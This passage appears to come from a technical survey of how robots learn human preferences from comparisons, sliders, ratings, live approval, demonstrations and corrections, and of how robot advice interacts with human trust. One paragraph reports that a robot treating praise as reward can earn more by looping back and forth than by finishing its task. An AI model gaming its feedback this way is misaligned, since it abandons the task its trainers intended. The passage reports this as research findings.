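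An "about equal" button lets people decline to choose when a comparison is hard. In the version used by Bıyık and colleagues, the probability of pressing it depends on a minimum noticeable difference, δ. With δ at 1, a person presses it 46% of the time when the two options have equal returns, and 4% of the time when the returns differ by 4. In simulations, the button reduced the number of wrong answers. They also gave each question a penalty, such as for the person's time, and proved that the robot should stop asking when even the best question is worth less than its penalty.

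Waiting for questions also burdens the person teaching the robot. In one of Bıyık's studies, the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each volume-removal question, and several participants complained about the delay. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) argues that researchers have focused mostly on how accurately the robot learns and less on the experience of teaching it.

Accuracy is hard to measure with real people because nobody knows their true weights. *CRED* (2026), a study of active learning in tabletop and navigation tasks, avoided this problem by giving participants instructions that defined the true reward. For example, participants were told that the robot could cross grass but might use more energy there. This made it possible to compare the learned reward with the intended one, but the participants were expressing assigned priorities instead of their own.

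### Recording the strength of a preference

A person who slightly prefers A and one who strongly prefers it give the same answer to an ordinary comparison. Wilde and colleagues replaced the two buttons with a slider that runs from −1, for a strong preference for B, to 1, for a strong preference for A. Without noise, its position is

slider = [R(A) − R(B)] / g

where g is the difference in return at which the person moves the slider all the way to one end. Larger differences leave it there.

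In the earlier pair, A is 2 units faster and 1 unit riskier. If g is 2, a person who sets the slider at 0.25 is reporting a difference of 0.5. If the two weights add up to 1, the speed weight must be exactly 0.5, whereas if the person had simply chosen A, the robot would know only that the speed weight is at least one third. In practice, some people move the slider to the end more readily than others, so the robot does not know g and has to learn it along with the weights.

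People do not place a slider this precisely either. Based on pilot trials, Wilde and colleagues assumed noise with a standard deviation of 0.35 for their user studies. A reading of 0.25 is then within one standard deviation of any true value from −0.10 to 0.60, so the speed weight could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.73.

The researchers first tested sliders on simulated drivers with ten features and much less noise, a standard deviation of 0.1. They measured alignment, which is 1 when the learned weights point in the same direction as the true ones. After 20 information-gain questions, alignment was 0.86 with sliders and 0.77 with choices that included an "about equal" option. Sliders improved the driving itself less, because trajectories planned with weights learned from choices already earned 97% of the best possible reward, compared with 100% for sliders.

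In the user studies, 18 people and then another 14 trained a Fetch robot to serve a drink, watching videos online because of the pandemic. Their preferences covered the type of drink, the robot's speed, the height of its path, and how it dealt with a pan in the way. Sliders gave the robot more information per question, and after ten questions with each method, the rewards learned from sliders predicted people's answers to new slider questions significantly better than those learned from choices. But participants did not rate the resulting trajectories significantly higher, so there is little evidence here that the extra information led to behaviour people liked better. They also found choices slightly easier to give, and did not find sliders significantly more expressive, although expressiveness was the reason for using them.

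### Ratings and shifting standards

A rating scores one trajectory at a time, for example from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). One way to learn from ratings is to divide the range of possible returns into five bands and look for weights that put most trajectories in the band matching their rating.

Fitting weights to ratings assumes that a 4 means the same thing throughout the session. Suppose a person gives an early movement a 4 because the robot's other attempts were terrible. An hour later, after many better attempts, they give an equally good movement a 3. If the robot was generally moving faster by then, it may attribute the lower rating to speed and reduce the weight on speed. Comparisons are less vulnerable to this drift because the person judges two trajectories shown together by the same standard, so a shift that affects both equally cancels out.

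*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) collected ratings from eight people for Reacher, a simulated arm that moves to a target. Unlike a simulated rater, the participants often gave different ratings to movements with similar returns. In this simple task, policies trained on the human ratings still performed almost as well as those trained on simulated ratings.

Some of the inconsistency may not have been error. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared short segments of robot behaviour. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the segment with the lower return under the task's official reward, because the other looked clumsy or indirect. They did this even though the screen showed both returns as a guide for close calls. Agreement with a benchmark's reward is therefore an imperfect test of feedback quality.

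### Live approval signals

People can also give feedback while the robot is moving. In Knox and Stone's TAMER framework, a trainer watches the robot and signals approval or disapproval, for instance by pressing one key for +1 and another for −1. The robot learns to predict the signal for each action in each state. In the original version, it takes the action with the highest predicted signal.

Human reaction time complicates learning because feedback typically arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event that prompted it. A robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds will have made 6 to 24 more by then, so TAMER spreads each signal over several recent actions.

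The original TAMER considers only the immediate signal, although a robot that plans ahead would normally be more capable. Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, explain that if such a robot treats approval as reward, it can gain more by repeating praised steps than by finishing the task, because people tend to give more praise than criticism. Suppose a trainer gives one point for every step towards a goal 19 steps away and ignores steps back. A robot that goes straight there collects 19 points, and then the task ends. One that keeps stepping forwards and backwards collects 50 points in 100 steps and can carry on indefinitely. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, two-thirds of trainers gave feedback that created at least one loop with a positive total.

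Knox and Stone sent the robot back to the start each time it reached the goal, so it could keep earning praise and no longer had an incentive to avoid the goal. Robots that gave substantial weight to future reward then learned successfully in a small grid world. Performance dropped again when the software updated nearby states more often than distant ones, as many learning methods do in larger tasks.

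TAMER also assumes that the same action in the same state deserves the same feedback, whatever the robot did before. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption with a virtual dog. Online participants had to teach it to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. In its first two attempts, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third attempt, every dog took the same acceptable but indirect route.

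For the first step of that third attempt, participants could give a rating from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 if the dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if it had behaved acceptably, and −10.8 if it had behaved well. People praised the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and otherwise tended to punish it.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest interpreting feedback as an advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the robot's current behaviour:

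advantage = expected return after this action − expected return under the current policy

If the bad, acceptable and good routes have returns of 2, 5 and 8, the acceptable route has an advantage of +3 for a robot that usually takes the bad route, 0 for one that usually takes the acceptable route, and −3 for one that usually takes the good route. But the participants punished dogs that already took the acceptable route, so the formula does not fully describe their feedback. They may also have been comparing the dog's behaviour with the behaviour they wanted.

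The advantage interpretation may explain why trainers give less feedback as a robot improves, although fatigue may too. Once the robot reliably does the right thing, doing it again is no longer an improvement. When praise fades for this reason, TAMER can wrongly lower its estimate of the action. In one demonstration, a trainer gave a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still and received a single reward. Because that reward was weaker than the earlier burst, TAMER lowered its estimate for staying, and the robot drove forward.

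MacGlashan and colleagues propose an alternative algorithm, COACH, that uses feedback to adjust the policy directly. Any positive signal makes the recent actions more likely, and any negative signal makes them less likely. The TurtleBot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up in stages. However, the only trainer was one of the researchers, who used teaching strategies that COACH was designed to exploit. Like behavioural cloning, COACH produces a policy but no trade-off weights to inspect or reuse.

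### Comparisons and neural networks

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses comparisons to train a neural network as the reward function in simulated robot tasks and Atari games. People choose between two short clips at a time. The network assigns a reward to each step in a clip, and the totals for the two clips go into the logistic formula. Training reduces the same cross-entropy loss. Meanwhile, the policy trains on the current reward function and produces new clips for people to compare.

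As with demonstrations, learning a reward function with a neural network doesn't require a list of features, but it takes far more data than learning a few weights. A choice between two 25-step clips gives only one piece of information about the rewards for 50 steps.

In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Biyik, Huynh and colleagues (2020) sought a compromise between weighted sums and rewards that need so much data. Their reward function is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the reward of a new trajectory from its similarity to trajectories people have already compared. The model also gives the uncertainty of each estimate, which the robot can use to choose its next question.

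## Combining kinds of feedback and allowing for human error

A demonstration and an answer to a comparison look very different, but a robot can use both in the same way. For each candidate set of weights, it calculates a likelihood, the probability that a person with those weights would have given that feedback. Multiplying the likelihoods produces a single posterior:

P(w | all feedback) ∝ P(demonstrations | w) × P(comparisons | w) × P(corrections | w) × P(w)

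Suppose a robot thinks a person is equally likely to be safety-minded or speed-minded. The person demonstrates a cautious route that a safety-minded person would take 60% of the time and a speed-minded person 30% of the time. The probability that they are safety-minded rises to 67%. They then choose the faster but slightly riskier trajectory from the earlier comparison, which a safety-minded person would choose 47.5% of the time and a speed-minded person 75% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities of the two choices gives 0.60 × 0.475 = 0.285 for a safety-minded person and 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.225 for a speed-minded one, so the probability that they are safety-minded falls to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.225), or 56%.

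Multiplying is correct only if each piece of feedback is independent of the others once the weights are known. Suppose the robot shows the same pair again and the person repeats their answer from memory. The second answer adds no evidence, but a robot that multiplies it in lowers the probability from 56% to 45% and changes its best guess. Different kinds of feedback can also share an error. A person who misjudges distances from where they are standing may demonstrate a route that is too close to an obstacle and then prefer similar routes in comparisons. The robot would treat the demonstration and the comparisons as independent evidence, although both reflect the same mistake.

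### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Bıyık and colleagues make this independence assumption in DemPref, a method that forms a rough belief from demonstrations and refines it with comparisons. The initial belief is

P(w | demonstrations) ∝ exp(κ_D · w·ΣΦ) × P(w)

where ΣΦ is the sum of the demonstrated feature totals and κ_D is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations. In most of their experiments, κ_D was only 0.02, which limits how far a demonstration can shift the belief. The formula leaves out the denominator Z(w) of the maximum-entropy model. This saves a great deal of computation, but a feature that is high in every possible trajectory can then shift the belief even though the person had no choice about it.

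The order of feedback matters here because the robot picks its own questions, and it can pick better ones once it has a rough idea of the weights. If the set of feedback were fixed, its order would not affect the posterior. Bıyık and colleagues proved that when the robot chooses questions by information gain, starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as ending with them. In simulations, the advantage was consistent but small.

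Having a demonstration at all made a larger difference. One demonstration and 10 comparisons produced weights as accurate as those from 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 with a simulated Fetch arm. On the arm, however, where good demonstrations are harder to produce, the robot learned more slowly from three demonstrations than from one, because the poorer demonstrations made it more confident in the wrong weights.

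In the user study, 15 people taught a real Fetch robot to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its arm low. Each person used two systems: one learned from five demonstrations, and the other from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these amounts because they gave similar accuracy with a simulated user. They then tested the robot in new layouts, and participants judged that the combined system did the task better and said they would rather use it again.

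The robot trained only on demonstrations often did not try to reach the goal. In several cases it had put too much weight on avoiding the block, so when the block was closer than in training, the learned reward no longer favored approaching the goal. However, many participants had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, and demonstrations might have worked better with easier controls. Participants did not find the combined system significantly easier to use.

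### Physical corrections

People can also push a robot arm onto a better path as it moves. Unlike a full demonstration, a physical correction changes only part of the movement.

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train neural-network rewards on all three kinds of feedback by turning everything into comparisons. The corrected segment should score higher than the original. The robot also generates smooth random variations of the corrected segment and treats them as worse, and it does the same with full demonstrations. Training minimises the sum of the cross-entropy losses:

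L = L(demonstrations) + L(corrections) + L(comparisons)

The generated variations can bring back double counting. Suppose the robot makes ten variations of one demonstration and considers two equally likely rewards. Under the first, a person would choose the demonstrated movement over any single variation 60% of the time, while under the second, all the movements are equally good. If the robot treats the ten comparisons as separate answers, the probability of the first reward rises to 86%. But the person made only one choice among eleven movements, and under the noisy-rational model that choice raises the probability only to 59%. Mehta and Losey do not calculate a posterior, but the number of comparisons the robot generates affects training in a similar way, because it sets how much each kind of feedback counts. Mehta and Losey gave all three kinds equal importance.

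The first test of the mixture used 15 simulated people, who gave six pieces of feedback in each condition. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons led to lower regret (the reward lost, judged by the person's true standard) than six pieces of only one or two kinds.

Fifteen real participants then taught an arm one of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping away from the person, or scooping and pouring. The mixed method had lower regret than all three rival methods at keeping away, and lower than two of them at the other tasks. The rivals differed from it in algorithm as well as feedback, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from mixing. Participants thought the robot had learned better with the mixed method, but they did not find the robot significantly easier to teach or significantly prefer giving several types of feedback.

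In a further test, ten simulated people each gave one demonstration and 19 corrections. When the robot knew all the relevant features, the neural network did no better than methods that learn a weighted sum, and sometimes did worse. When one or more features were missing, the network had lower regret than the feature-trace method of Bobu and colleagues in all three tasks, even though that method also received ten traces for each missing feature. Bobu and colleagues' own experiments were more favourable to feature traces.

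### Choosing the kind of question

A demonstration can provide more information than a yes-or-no answer, but it usually takes more effort. INQUIRE, a framework that Fitzgerald and colleagues published in 2022, lets a robot choose the kind of question as well as its content. As Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, INQUIRE represents feedback as a set of accepted behaviours and a set of rejected ones. If a robot has five possible actions and the person approves the one it takes, that action is accepted and the other four are rejected. If the person disapproves, the sets are reversed. The likelihood is

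P(accepted | w) = sum of exp(κ·R) over accepted actions / sum of exp(κ·R) over all actions

If a reward function rates all five actions equally, approval of one action has a likelihood of 1/5 and disapproval 4/5. Disapproval usually narrows the weights less than approval does, because it leaves four actions that the person might want.

When the likelihoods have the same form, the robot can compare feedback formats by the information it expects from each and the effort each takes. Suppose a demonstration would provide 0.8 bits and take 60 seconds, while a comparison would provide 0.3 bits and take 10 seconds. The comparison is the better choice because it provides 0.030 bits per second, while the demonstration provides 0.013. If the person ignored two out of three comparisons and the robot still lost 10 seconds each time, the rate for comparisons would fall to 0.010 and the demonstration would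 be better.

Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, include this chance of getting no answer. Their robot knows its main task but has to learn which side effects to avoid, such as breaking a vase on the way to its goal. It can use seven formats, including approval of single actions, corrections, rankings and tracking the person's gaze. The robot groups similar states and asks more questions about groups where earlier feedback contradicted its predictions. It then picks the format with the highest score:

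score = p / (V·c) + √(log t / n)

Here p is the chance of an answer, c is the effort, t is the number of the current round, and n is the number of times the robot has received feedback in that format, plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. The second term encourages the robot to try formats it has rarely used. V is the remaining mismatch between the feedback and the robot's updated predictions. Anand and Saisubramanian call V information gain, but because V is in the denominator, the formula favours formats whose feedback the robot already fits well, which may not be the formats that would teach it most.

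They report efficient learning in four simulated tasks, but they assume that answers are immediate and accurate, and that the person's probability of responding in each format is known in advance.

### A wrong rationality coefficient

The weight a robot should give each kind of feedback depends on how reliably people provide it. A person may answer comparisons carefully but give poor demonstrations with a keyboard, so one rationality coefficient may not suit both. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that overestimating the coefficient does more harm than underestimating it.

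The search mission shows why. The robot again starts by considering health weights of 0.6 and 0.8 equally likely. The true weight is 0.6, but the person mistakenly deploys the armoured robot at a threat probability of 0.4. At the next building, with the same threat probability, they correctly go in without it.

| Assumed rationality coefficient | Probability of the wrong weight after the mistake | After the correct choice |
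|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57% | 50% |
| 1 | 82% | 56% |
| 5 | more than 99.9% | 88% |

With a coefficient of 5, the robot becomes almost certain after the mistake that the weight is 0.8, and one correct choice is not enough to reverse this. With a coefficient of 0.2, it learns slowly but stays close to even odds. Ghosal and colleagues also prove that if a person never makes mistakes, their true reward remains among the best-fitting ones however low the coefficient is; a low coefficient only leaves the robot less certain than it could be.

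They propose estimating the coefficient separately for each kind of feedback. In a calibration phase, the person gives feedback according to an assigned reward that the robot knows. With the scale of the reward fixed, the robot can estimate the coefficient. In their simulations, 20 pieces of calibration feedback came before five pieces about an unknown reward. When the simulated people were very inconsistent, the robot learned much better rewards with the fitted coefficient than with the default of 1, and the results were close to those with the true coefficient.

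Fitting the coefficient also helped when people made systematic errors, such as thinking only about the near future, and Ghosal and colleagues report a benefit in a user study. Fitting can keep the robot from becoming too confident in biased feedback, although it does not correct the bias. Calibration takes the person's time, though, and people may be more or less careful with an assigned goal than with their own.

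The coefficient also affects which kind of feedback the robot should request. Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable, but less informative when people were unreliable, even if the same low coefficient applied to both. This limits the case for always starting with demonstrations, because Bıyık and colleagues' proof concerns the best order for feedback that the robot will collect anyway, and a poor demonstration may not be worth requesting at all.

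### False beliefs about the robot

A person can have clear preferences, answer consistently and still mislead the robot because they misunderstand how it works. Suppose a spill has a penalty of 10, and someone thinks a coffee-carrying robot has a 50% chance of spilling if it holds an umbrella. If they still want it to use the umbrella in the rain, their penalty for the robot getting wet must be more than 5. But if the real chance of a spill is 10% and the robot assumes the person knows this, it will conclude only that the penalty for getting wet is more than 1.

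In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) infer both the weights and the person's beliefs about the robot. Their method, GeReL, assumes that people rate a robot's behaviour by how closely it matches what they expect. For each combination of weights and beliefs, GeReL works out the policy the person would expect and predicts high ratings for actions that this policy makes likely. It then looks for combinations that explain the actual ratings.

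In a simulated grid world, the raters mistakenly believed that the robot's "up" action moved it down and its "down" action moved it up. GeReL learned rewards at a distance of 12.2 from the true ones, compared with 26.7 for a version that assumed the raters' beliefs were correct and 23.3 for maximum-entropy learning. The last two methods learned the opposite of the true preferences.

Gong and Zhang then showed online participants either a humanoid or a simpler mobile robot delivering coffee, with 12 valid responses for each. People thought the humanoid was more likely to spill while using an umbrella (3.58 out of 5, against 2.92 for the other robot), although it was less likely to in the task. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). From ratings of seven demonstrations per robot, GeReL inferred that people cared more about the humanoid getting wet, while the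 version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred the opposite.

The evidence for people's true preferences was each participant's answer to a single question. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that learning people's beliefs also makes the problem more ambiguous, because a low rating may come from different priorities or a different idea of what the robot can do. Where possible, explaining the robot's abilities before asking for feedback would be simpler, though it might not change what people believe.

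### Answers that reflect regret

The usual formula for comparisons assumes that people add up the reward in each clip and tend to choose the higher total. In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people instead respond to regret, here the reward a robot gives up during a clip compared with the best it could have done from the same starting point. When actions have predictable outcomes,

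regret(ξ) = V(start) − [R(ξ) + V(end)]

where V is the highest return still available from a state. The logistic formula then uses the difference in regret:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ·[regret(B) − regret(A)]))

Suppose every step has a penalty of 1 and passing close to a person has a penalty of 3. In clip A, a robot takes two steps to its goal, and the only path there passes close to a person. Its total reward is −5, but its regret is zero because it had no better option. In clip B, another robot steps forward and back in an empty corridor. Its total reward is −2 and its regret is 2 because it wasted two steps.

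With a rationality coefficient of 1, someone who responds to regret chooses A 88% of the time, while the summed-reward formula gives 5%. Both clips have two steps, so time doesn't affect the comparison. A robot using that formula can therefore explain the choice only by reducing the penalty for passing close to people. After enough answers like this, the robot could learn to pass close to people even when it has another route.

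Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved that a robot using their model can find a reward equivalent to the person's, given unlimited answers based on regret. They showed that the summed-reward model lacks this guarantee in several settings. Their model also predicted real people's choices better and produced policies that matched people's preferences more closely. Its drawback is the extra planning needed to compute or approximate V for each candidate reward. It also assumes that people know what the best behaviour would have been, so false beliefs about the robot could cause errors in this model too.

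### Learning from shared work

A person working alongside a robot may be too busy to give much feedback, so Candon and colleagues also used the person's actions as evidence of their preferences. In their pizza-making task, the robot passes ingredients to the person, who assembles the pizza. The robot is given the recipe but not the person's preferences, such as putting cheese on before sauce or keeping only one ingredient on the shared work surface.

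One set of eight weights describes what the person wants from both partners. The person gives explicit feedback by pressing a button to approve or disapprove of the robot's action. They also give implicit feedback through each action they take, because the robot treats it as a noisy-rational choice over the alternatives. If someone adds cheese while sauce is also within reach, the robot becomes more confident that they want cheese first. The robot multiplies the likelihoods as before, with a separate rationality coefficient for each kind of feedback.

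The researchers ran 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each. They measured the distance between the learned and true weights, and for the real participants they also reported the share of the robot's actions that would conflict with the person's preferences.

| Feedback | Simulation: error in weights | 21 participants: error in weights | 21 participants: conflicting actions |
|---|---|---|---|
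| Buttons only | 0.25 | 1.01 | 47% |
| Person's actions only | 0.24 | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.85 | 36% |

The simulated people gave accurate button feedback at every step, while real participants, who made three pizzas each, could press the buttons whenever they chose. For the real participants, feedback type had no statistically significant effect on the error in the learned weights (p = 0.07), and combining both kinds led to slightly more conflicting actions than the person's actions alone. The researchers ran the learning afterwards on recorded data, so nobody worked with a robot that had adapted to them.

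In the simulations, the weights were again less accurate when the robot used a wrong rationality coefficient and so misjudged how consistently people chose their own actions. For the real participants, the researchers fitted both coefficients from a single practice pizza.

Sharing one set of weights also assumes that people want the robot to have the same priorities they do. This is plausible for the order of pizza ingredients, but Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

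## Turning learned weights into recommendations

A robot that works alone can plan directly with the weights it has learned. But in the search mission, the robot advises a person, and even an accurate health weight is of little use if the person ignores its recommendations. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) therefore gives the robot a running estimate of the person's trust, which the robot uses to interpret the person's choices and plan its advice.

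### One building at a time

At each building, the team goes through the same steps:

1. A drone scans the building and reports the probability of a threat.
2. The robot recommends deploying the armoured robot or going in without it, based on its current estimates of the person's trust and health weight.
3. The person follows the recommendation or does the opposite.
4. The robot uses that choice to update its probabilities for the person's health weight.
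5. The search reveals whether there was a threat, and the robot updates its estimate of trust.

Trust is a number t between 0 and 1. The robot tracks it with two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones, and its best estimate is

t = α / (α + β)

The two totals define a Beta distribution, which also describes how uncertain the estimate is. Good advice adds a fixed amount to α, and bad advice adds a fixed amount to β. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a similar mission and added 10 for a success and 20 for a failure, because failures affect people's trust more. If both totals start at 50, one success raises trust from 0.50 to 0.55, while one failure lowers it to 0.42. Each new experience changes trust less as the totals grow.

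Once the robot knows whether there was a threat, it scores the advice by calculating which action would have been better under the person's weights. This can penalise sound advice. For a person with a health weight of 0.8, deploying is the better choice at a threat probability of 0.3, but 70% of such buildings contain no threat, and in those the deployment looks like a waste of time.

*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) tested this scoring rule on 45 people, who each searched 100 houses and rated their trust after every one. With the rule's amounts fitted to each person, its predictions of trust were typically off by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. They were less accurate for people whose trust swung rapidly than for those whose trust stayed mostly high or mostly low.

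The model also has to predict how trust affects choices. Bhat and Shi assume that with probability t, the person simply does what the robot recommends. Otherwise they decide for themselves, following the noisy-rational model. If q is the probability that they would have picked the recommended action on their own, then

P(follow) = t + (1−t)·q

P(reject) = (1−t)·(1−q)

### What accepted and rejected advice reveals

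Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to health weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the threat probability and trust are both 0.5, and the rationality coefficient is 1. A person choosing alone would deploy the armoured robot 27% of the time if their weight were 0.6 and 88% of the time if it were 0.8.

First, suppose the robot advises going in without protection and the person deploys anyway. The probability of this is 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.13 with the lower weight and 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 with the higher one. The posterior probability of the higher weight is 0.44/(0.44 + 0.13), or about 0.77.

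Now suppose the robot advises deploying and the person does so. The probabilities become 0.5 + 0.13 = 0.63 and 0.5 + 0.44 = 0.94, and the posterior is 0.94/(0.94 + 0.63), or about 0.60. The same action in the same building is weaker evidence this time because the person may have followed the advice without agreeing with it.

| Trust | Probability of the higher weight after deploying on advice | After deploying against advice |
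|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.77 |

The last column does not change because the factor (1−t) is the same for both weights and cancels. In this model, a rejection shows that the person decided for themselves, so it is as informative as a choice made without advice. An acceptance becomes less informative as trust rises. A robot whose advice people nearly always follow therefore learns slowly what they want.

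If the robot ignored the effect of trust, it would treat a person's acceptance of its advice as evidence that the advice was right. Suppose the true weight is 0.6, trust is 0.9, and the robot recommends deploying in three such buildings in a row. The person follows all three recommendations about 80% of the time. When that happens, the robot would become 97% sure of the wrong weight if it treated the acceptances as free choices, but only 55% sure if it allowed for trust.

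To make the correction, the robot needs a measure of how much the person trusts it. Bhat and Shi asked participants to report this on a slider after every building, which would soon become tiresome outside an experiment. In some tasks, the robot may be able to estimate trust from the person's behaviour instead. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) models people who could send a delivery robot out on its own or control it by hand, and reports that the model's trust estimates corresponded to the trust people reported.

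### Planning over later buildings

The robot gives each possible recommendation a value:

value = expected reward at this building + γ × expected value of the remaining buildings

Here γ is the discount factor. The second term depends on the likely level of trust after the recommendation. The robot plans backwards, one building at a time, starting from the last. There it picks the recommendation with the highest expected immediate reward, because no buildings remain after it.

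The choice formulas show how trust enters the first term. Recommending protection makes the person deploy with probability t + (1−t)·q, where q is now their own probability of deploying. Recommending against it leaves that probability at (1−t)·q. The difference is exactly t, so

advantage of recommending protection = t × (R₁ − R₀)

where R₁ and R₀ are the expected rewards of deploying and going in unprotected, judged by whichever weights the robot is planning with. With a health weight of 0.8 and a threat probability of 0.5, deploying is better by 2. The right advice is then worth 1 more than the wrong advice at a trust of 0.5, but only 0.2 more at a trust of 0.1. A planner that looks ahead has a reason to build trust before it is needed.

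*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) tested this kind of planning on a robot that acts instead of advising. A robot arm cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table, and the person could step in and move any object. A robot that ignored trust reached for the wine glass first, because it was worth the most points, and people often stopped it. The trust-aware robot started with the bottles, where a failure would do no harm, and left the glass until last.

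Teams with the trust-aware robot earned significantly more points, among 201 people who watched videos online and among 20 who worked with a real arm. People intervened on the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in person. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots, so the benefit seems to have come from the order in which the robot built trust and took risks. The robot never failed in these experiments, so every intervention cost the team points. With a less reliable robot, some interventions would have prevented a breakage.

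### When matching weights matters in simulation

Bhat and colleagues simulated missions to find out when differences between the person's and the robot's weights damage trust. They fixed the chance that a building contained a threat at 0.3 in one set of missions and 0.7 in another, and varied the health weights of both the person and the robot. Trust at the end of the mission fell most when one partner was cautious and the other took risks, and it fell much more at the higher threat level.

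They also compared an adaptive robot, which learned the person's health weight and planned with it, against one that kept its own weight at 0.5. At that weight, protection is not worth recommending unless the threat is certain. Advising against protection is always right for people with a weight below 0.5, and they trusted both robots highly. People who cared more about health trusted the fixed robot less as the threat level rose, but they kept trusting the adaptive robot.

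The hindsight rule explains why the threat level matters so much. To a person with a weight of 0.7, advice to go in unprotected looks right whenever the building is empty, which happens 70% of the time at the lower threat level and 30% at the higher one. With Guo and colleagues' amounts of 10 and 20, trust would drift towards 0.54 at the lower level and 0.18 at the higher one, even though the advice is the same.

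Even with identical weights, trust was generally low when the person and the robot were both extremely cautious. At a health weight of 0.95, protection is worth using whenever the threat probability is above about 0.05, and in a town where 70% of buildings are empty, most of those deployments look wasteful afterwards. The simulated person judges the robot by these results, even though the robot is maximising expected reward under the person's own weights.

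The simulated people made choices and updated their trust exactly as the robot's model assumes, so these results show what the model implies. Finding out whether real people react the same way requires an experiment.

### Two experiments with people

Bhat and Shi ran two experiments with students at the University of Michigan, 30 in the first and 24 in the second. Each participant completed three missions of 40 buildings, with a different robot each time and in a balanced order:

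- The non-learner assumed that the person's weights were the same as its own.
- The non-adaptive learner estimated the person's weights and used them to predict trust and choices, but still planned with its own.
- The adaptive learner estimated the person's weights and planned with them.

In the first experiment, the researchers gave the robots an informed prior built from earlier participants in the same task, who mostly favoured health. In the second, they used a uniform prior, which treats every health weight as equally likely.

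| Prior | Robot | Mean trust (0–1) | Recommendations followed, out of 40 | Intended reliance (1–7) | Performance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Non-learner | 0.73 | 36.0 | 4.3 | 61.5 |
| Informed | Non-adaptive learner | 0.71 | 35.3 | 4.1 | 60.3 |
| Informed | Adaptive learner | 0.72 | 36.0 | 3.7 | 55.8 |
| Uninformed | Non-learner | 0.42 | 28.2 | 2.2 | 45.9 |
| Uninformed | Non-adaptive learner | 0.45 | 28.7 | 2.4 | 49.1 |
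| Uninformed | Adaptive learner | 0.65 | 35.6 | 3.6 | 51.6 |

With the uninformed prior, the adaptive learner did significantly better than both other robots on trust, agreement and intended reliance. Participants also found it less frustrating to work with. By the last building, average trust was 0.64 in the adaptive learner and 0.33 in the non-learner. The non-adaptive learner also estimated people's weights but scored close to the non-learner on all of these measures, so learning the weights did little for trust unless the robot also changed its advice. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), an earlier study by Bhat, Lyons and colleagues with 12 engineering students, also found the highest trust in the adaptive robot.

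With the informed prior, trust and agreement did not differ significantly between the robots. Bhat and Shi suggest that the starting estimate was already so close to people's weights that little was left to learn. Participants intended to rely on the adaptive robot significantly less than on the non-learner, possibly because its small adjustments made it harder to predict. This was the only significant difference among the experiment's seven measures, so it could also be due to chance.

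Mean trust was 0.73 for the non-learner with the informed prior and 0.65 for the adaptive robot that started from scratch. Different people took part in the two experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a good estimate of the average person's weights may work as well as personal adaptation. This may be less true outside a fairly uniform group of students. Every robot also treated a person's weights as constant during a mission. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2025) later reconsidered this assumption in *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust*.

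Objective performance did not differ significantly in either experiment. The score weighted the remaining health and time by the priorities each participant had stated beforehand. With the uninformed prior, it averaged 45.9 for the non-learner and 51.6 for the adaptive learner, but scores varied widely between people (standard deviations of 16 and 19), and a study of this size could easily miss a modest improvement. The University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024), a news article about the study, claims that adapting improved team performance as well as trust, but the data support the performance claim only for how well participants felt they had performed.

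Bhat and colleagues, who analysed the same 24 participants, suggest that people had enough information to decide without the robot. The screen showed them the threat probability and the average search time with and without protection, and they seem to have made similar choices whichever robot they worked with. On this reading, the adaptive robot learned to recommend what people were going to do anyway. That would explain why agreement was higher and workload lower, but mission outcomes were no better. In a task where the robot has information the person lacks, more trust could have a larger effect on the outcome, whether good or bad.

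### Whether to adopt a person's weights

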